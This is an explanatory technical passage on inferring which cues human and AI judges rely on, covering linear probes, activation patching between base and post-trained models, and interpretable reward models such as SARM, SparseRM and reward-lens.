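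Spurious cues probably explain part of the gap. When the researchers removed the influence of 70 suspect features from the story votes, the full-text model's AUC fell by 0.05, and they estimated that it would level off at 0.73. Compared with the limit of 0.668 for the named criteria, that gives a gap of 27% instead of 43%. Their tests also caught every artificial clue they planted, such as a footnote mark that appeared mostly on successful jokes, but real spurious cues may be subtler. The full-text model's better agreement with people's choices doesn't rule out spurious cues, because a spurious cue that predicts those choices would also improve the agreement.

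The best evidence for a shared unstated standard is that the gap tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (correlation 0.46 across 28 tasks). This fits the sociologist Harry Collins's idea that groups develop norms that their members learn by participating. But votes by large crowds may also depend more on timing and visibility, so spurious cues could also explain the correlation. Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the gap is tacit knowledge.

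A further experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could choose pairs of stories that score the same on every named criterion but differ in the full-text model's prediction, and show them to new readers from the same community without dates or vote counts. If the readers consistently preferred the story with the higher prediction, a cue outside the text would be an unlikely explanation. If they could also say why, and a better coding of their reasons closed the gap, then the search or the measurement would have been at fault.

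The same comparison would be useful for auditing an AI judge. The auditor would train a model to predict the judge's verdicts from the full text and measure how much better it predicts them than a regression on the named cues does. Spangher and colleagues first removed spurious cues to isolate what people value, but an auditor should keep them in. If an AI judge gives higher scores to answers with a footnote mark, that preference is part of its policy, and the audit needs to find it.

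## Reading cue use from inside a model

A researcher has to infer a human judge's cue use from the verdicts. If the judge is a language model or reward model whose weights are available, the researcher can also record the model's internal computation as it judges a case, change that computation, and see whether the verdict changes. This can provide evidence of mechanistic use.

A language model splits a prompt into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in several dozen layers. After each layer, every token has an *internal state*, a list of several thousand numbers. A token's state can depend on the states of earlier tokens but not later ones, and the model computes its answer from the last token's state. A reward model works the same way but turns that state into a score.

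### What a probe can show

A *linear probe* tests whether these states contain information about a cue. The researcher runs the model on texts for which the cue is known, records one state for each text, and fits a logistic regression that predicts the cue from the numbers in the state. If the regression predicts the cue well for new texts, the states contain that information.

The verdict may still not depend on it. In most reward models the last step is

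score = w·h + b

where h is the final state, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and w·h means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Suppose the final states of polite and rude answers differ by a shift v. This shift changes the score by w·v. If w·v is zero, politeness has no effect on the score through this shift, but a probe could decode politeness perfectly.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, trained probes on the final states of many reward models for six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. No reward model ranked high on all six. The researchers also trained ten reward models and used each one to train a language model. For every quality, the correlation between the probe's accuracy and the language model's win rate on that quality was above 0.8. But the reward models differed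 in size and amount of training data, and either could have improved both probe accuracy and win rate.

Some of the probe scores may also mean very little. Probes on five reward models of two to eight billion parameters all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. That would happen if the probes gave every response the more common label.

Huo and colleagues also tried to identify which qualities a reward model relies on for a particular response. They grouped the states of labelled responses into clusters for each quality, then measured the distance from the new response's state to the centre of each cluster, taking a short distance as a sign of reliance. But a shift with a w·v of zero changes the distance without changing the score, so distance is poor evidence of use. It may still be useful for spotting unfamiliar responses. When the researchers ignored the rewards of responses far from every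 cluster during training, the resulting model had a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training.

### Encoding and readout

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) divides the judge's half of the lens into two stages: *encoding*, in which the model turns the cues in a text into internal states, and *readout*, in which it turns those states into an answer. A judge can go wrong at either stage, and comparing probe results with the model's answers helps show which.

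Laubrock asked six base models whether German texts were by a person or an AI. (A base model has learned to continue text but has not yet had the further training, called *post-training*, that makes it an assistant.) The measure of accuracy was *sensitivity*, or d′, which doesn't depend on how readily the judge says "AI". Laubrock calculated it as

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

where the AUC measures how well the judge ranks AI texts above human ones, and z converts it into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and an AUC of 0.76 gives a d′ of 1. A negative d′ means that the judge tends to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. For the models' answers, the score was the log probability of "AI" minus that of "human".

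| | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 300 | 103 | 238 |
| Probes (median) | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Answers of base models | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −0.12 to 1.64 |
| Answers after post-training | −0.81 to 0.28 | −1.01 to 0.07 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The probes did far better than the answers, many of which put the texts in the wrong order. A general reluctance to say "AI" can't explain the wrong order, because it would lower every text's score equally without changing their order. The models did have strong biases of that kind, and in 23 of 36 conditions they gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The negative values therefore reflect how the models' preferences varied between texts, even when their answers were nearly constant.

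The lens model equation helps explain the errors on the chat messages. Laubrock measured 34 properties of each message and regressed both authorship and the models' scores on them. After post-training, G was between −0.49 and −0.61 for four of the models, so they used these cues largely in the wrong direction. Most treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI. The AI messages in this set imitated a private group chat, and they used more verbs and adverbs. OLMo 2 was an exception, with a G of 0.37.

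Laubrock describes the result as a case of a model that "represents something but says something else", which may be too strong for authorship. The probes were trained on labelled examples of the same kind of text, while the models had to answer without any. On the chat messages, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, with no language model, did at least as well as the probes. When Laubrock trained probes on the newspaper segments and applied them to the chat messages, those for Gemma and Qwen3 also got the order wrong, with a d′ of about −0.5. A probe trained on labelled examples from the same collection could identify AI texts from the models' states, but this doesn't show that the models had identified the author and then failed to report it.

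### Post-training made some judgements worse and others better

Comparing six models on three sets of texts, before and after post-training, gives 18 comparisons. The sensitivity of the answers fell in 14 of them. The average change was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). For a judge that started at chance, a fall of 0.34 would lower the AUC from 0.50 to about 0.40. Individual results were less dependable, since only 8 of the 18 showed a fall with all three prompt wordings.

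Other researchers can't repeat these tests on the same texts. The students who wrote the chat messages haven't been asked for permission to publish them, the newspaper articles are confidential, and the textbook summaries are copyrighted. Laubrock therefore ran a second test on public data, asking whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true.

Post-training mostly helped here. Probes could decode the truth of the statements perfectly in all six base models, but the d′ of the answers was only 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. After post-training, it rose to 3.10 for OLMo 2 and 4.54 for Apertus, the latter being the highest value the test could give. Both Gemma models also improved. Qwen3 stayed at 4.54, while OLMo 3 fell from 4.54 to 3.80.

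The base models may have been ignoring the word "not". When Laubrock trained a probe on ordinary statements and applied it to the negated ones, the probe got them backwards in both OLMo 2 and Apertus. It had apparently learned to detect whether the city and country belonged together. The models' answers may have depended on the same information, but Laubrock didn't check this statement by statement.

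### Exchanging states between two versions of a model

Laubrock used *activation patching* to locate the change. A post-trained model has the same structure as its base model and starts from the same weights, so states from one can work in the other. Laubrock ran one version on a prompt and saved its states after a certain layer, then ran the other version on the same prompt, replacing its states for some of the tokens with the saved ones. If the second version then answers as the first would, those states carry the difference between the two.

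The next table shows the results for Apertus on the textbook summaries, measured halfway through its 32 layers. The fine-tuned version had completed only the first stage of post-training, *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations.

| States exchanged | d′ of fine-tuned version with base states | d′ of base version with fine-tuned states |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | 0.43 |
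| Tokens of the text | −0.11 | 0.43 |
| Tokens after the text | 0.41 | −0.42 |

Swapping the states of the text made almost no difference. Swapping the states of the question and answer prompt that followed it restored the base model's sensitivity when done in one direction and removed it when done in the other. The pattern was the same in OLMo 2. This is good evidence that, by the middle layers, the difference lay in the states of the prompt tokens, which draw information from the text, rather than in the states of the text.

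Exchanging states between the base and fine-tuned versions doesn't show which step caused the difference, because by layer 16 the later tokens have already drawn on the text 16 times. The text's own states carried between 22% and 46% of the difference in the lower layers of Apertus, but none in OLMo 2. Exchanges can also create effects that neither version has. For example, the base version with fine-tuned states scored −0.42, well below the fine-tuned version's −0.04.

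For negated statements, the two models' results were reversed. In OLMo 2, putting the fine-tuned states of the statement into the base model after layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement, even with the base model's later layers unchanged. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 encoded a negated statement, and the base model's readout could already use the better encoding. In Apertus, the statement's states never produced more than 23% of the improvement. So post-training can change encoding as well as readout. Laubrock traced the change in only two models for authorship and four for negation, all with 12 billion parameters or fewer.

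A training experiment gives more direct evidence about readout. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 news texts correctly labeled as human- or AI-written. The model's d′ rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but fell to −0.58 on the chat messages. With random labels, d′ was −0.06, 0.03 and −0.21, respectively. Probes showed almost no change in how the model encoded the texts.

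Laubrock then compared the newly trained model's scores on the 300 chat messages with those of a probe that had learned to recognise AI news in the original base model. The correlation was 0.68, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels. Training had apparently taught the model to read out the cues that distinguish AI news from human news, even for chat messages, where those cues mislead. The experiment doesn't explain why ordinary post-training makes authorship judgements worse, because training on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce that decline.

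### Reward models with visible weights

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model, SARM, whose readout anyone can inspect. They trained a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that HypotheSAEs uses to discover cues, on states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model. They then discarded the layers above it and trained the rest on preference data. The score is

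score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

where each z is the strength of one feature and only a small fraction of the features are active for any response. The weights are part of the calculation, so nobody has to estimate them from verdicts. They have no sampling error, however strongly the features correlate. But as with any raw weight, a feature's importance also depends on how much the feature varies.

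The feature names are much less certain. GPT-4o proposed them after reading passages that activated each feature. One feature with a positive weight is named "ethical considerations", but one of its three published examples is a stock closing line inviting the user to ask more questions. SARM might be rewarding ethical content, polite endings or both, so we can see what Laubrock calls the readout but not the encoding.

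This transparency didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the largest SARM scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model with more parameters. Two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2. Replacing the autoencoder's features with an untrained layer of the same size lowered the largest model's score to 68.4, so the features contributed some of its accuracy.

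Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could adjust SARM's preferences. They used a method from *SAFER* (2025) to pick the feature most closely associated with safe responses, then multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose for safe responses to safety questions and hardly changed for the other responses as a group.

Part of this result was inevitable, because increasing a positive weight in a weighted sum raises the score wherever the feature is active and nowhere else. The test therefore shows that the feature is active mainly on safe responses, but not that it detects safety. It might instead detect the wording of a refusal. Editing responses so that safety and wording vary separately would better test whether the feature's name is accurate.

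*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is less transparent. It selects 128 features that are more often active in preferred responses and 128 that are more often active in rejected ones. Each feature corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern of change in the state. The method measures how far a response's state points in each of the 256 directions and feeds the results into a small neural network. Because that network can combine its inputs nonlinearly, no feature has a fixed weight.

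The next table compares the accuracy of the same kind of network with different inputs.

| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| The whole state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

SparseRM was more accurate than most of the ordinary reward models in the comparison, with less than 1% as many trainable parameters. But random directions did nearly as well as the selected ones, much as random weights did in Dawes's tests. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the chosen features are the ones that matter. Liu and colleagues did not test whether changing a particular feature changes the score as expected.

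### Looking inside ordinary reward models

Researchers can also split the score of a reward model that wasn't built to be readable. If an autoencoder approximates the final state as a sum of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, the weight of the first feature is w·d₁. *IR³* (2026) uses these weights to produce a "scorecard" of features that raise or lower the reward. The scorecard is only as accurate as the autoencoder's approximation, whereas SARM's sum is exact.

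Even when components' contributions add up exactly to a model's score, they can mislead about which components cause it. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, split the scores of two reward models into direct contributions from 64 components, two in each layer. He then swapped each component's output between a preferred and a rejected response to see how much the score changed. The components with the largest contributions weren't the ones whose swaps changed the score most. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 for a Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

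One reason is that changing an early component also changes what every later one receives. In one Skywork example, swapping a component in the first layer had the largest effect, 30.3 points, although its direct contribution was unremarkable. Nadaf suggests that swapping late components does little because other parts of the model compensate. Compensation can't explain the result for the last layer, which had the largest direct contribution, because only a normalisation step and the weighted sum come after it. Nadaf tested only one pair of responses for each of three qualities, so the correlations are very uncertain.

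Nadaf came closer to testing names by adding directions for six concepts to the models' states. In Skywork, the score rose linearly as he added more of any one direction. He takes this as a strong sign that the model represents the concepts as directions. But adding a multiple of a direction v to the final state h changes w·h by the same multiple of w·v, so almost any direction added near the end of the model would produce a linear change. The slopes were nearly proportional to how closely each direction aligned with w, as this explanation predicts.

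The directions' names look doubtful too. Adding "confidence" and adding "hedging" raised Skywork's score by similar amounts, though the two are near opposites. When Nadaf compared actual responses, Skywork gave lower scores to the more confident ones. He used only two pairs, so a larger set of edited responses could still show that confidence raises the score. If it doesn't, the "confidence" direction must contain something else that does.
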